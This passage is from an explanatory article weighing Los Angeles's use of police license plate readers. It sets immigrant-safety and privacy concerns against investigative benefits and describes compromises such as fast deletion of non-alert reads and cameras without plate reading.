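The argument is especially strong for people who have reason to fear an agency the city doesn't control. The Los Angeles Times reported that several speakers at a rally before the Police Commission's March meeting said continuing to share surveillance data undercut Los Angeles's promise to be a haven for immigrants and people seeking gender-affirming care. Mau Trejo of the group Students Deserve said the data reached not only ICE but other agencies that "criminalize and impact young people". Trejo also said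 the data was being sold, but the published evidence on Los Angeles doesn't show that. In October, Hernandez accused her colleagues of condemning federal immigration policy while expanding surveillance that could put the same families at risk.

Police and their supporters say the readers collect less than people fear. Goddard told the committee that they record what anyone could see in public, don't identify the driver or passengers, and don't create data fields for race, ethnicity, medical status or immigration status. State law also bars sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies, according to MyNewsLA, and LAPD policy forbids searches based solely on protected activity such as protest.

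That addresses the fear that the camera itself sorts people by race or immigration status, but not the concern about location, because a car's stored movements can reveal the same things even if the system has no data field for them. The ban on sharing also works only if partner agencies obey it and courts accept the attorney general's reading of the law.

The better reply is that a city loses leads when it gives up the readers. Councilmember Traci Park, who represents Pacific Palisades, said the readers help keep communities like hers safe and that the LAPD needs them because it is struggling to recruit and retain officers. A short-staffed department can't easily make up for lost leads by putting more detectives on a case. The shooting in El Cerrito, where a home camera recorded the suspect's car but not its plate, is an example of what police can lose. People who want no readers can reasonably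 argue that removing them is still worth it, but they should accept that some investigations will take longer and a few may fail.

A city could also compromise by keeping the alerts and, within minutes, deleting any read that doesn't trigger one, as New Hampshire does. That looks like a good compromise for a city that mainly wants to recover stolen cars, though it wouldn't prevent wrongful stops. It's much worse for detectives investigating a shooting, who could no longer search past reads.

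Soto-Martinez's own Council District 13 is considering another compromise. In November, it declined a donation of plate readers that the LAPD had planned to install on Western Avenue, and it may instead install cameras without plate-reading technology, according to LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026). Detectives could still watch the video after a crime, but they couldn't type in a plate number to see everywhere the car had been. The district would need to make sure nobody can add plate reading later through a software update, since a camera sharp enough to help detectives may also be sharp enough to read plates.
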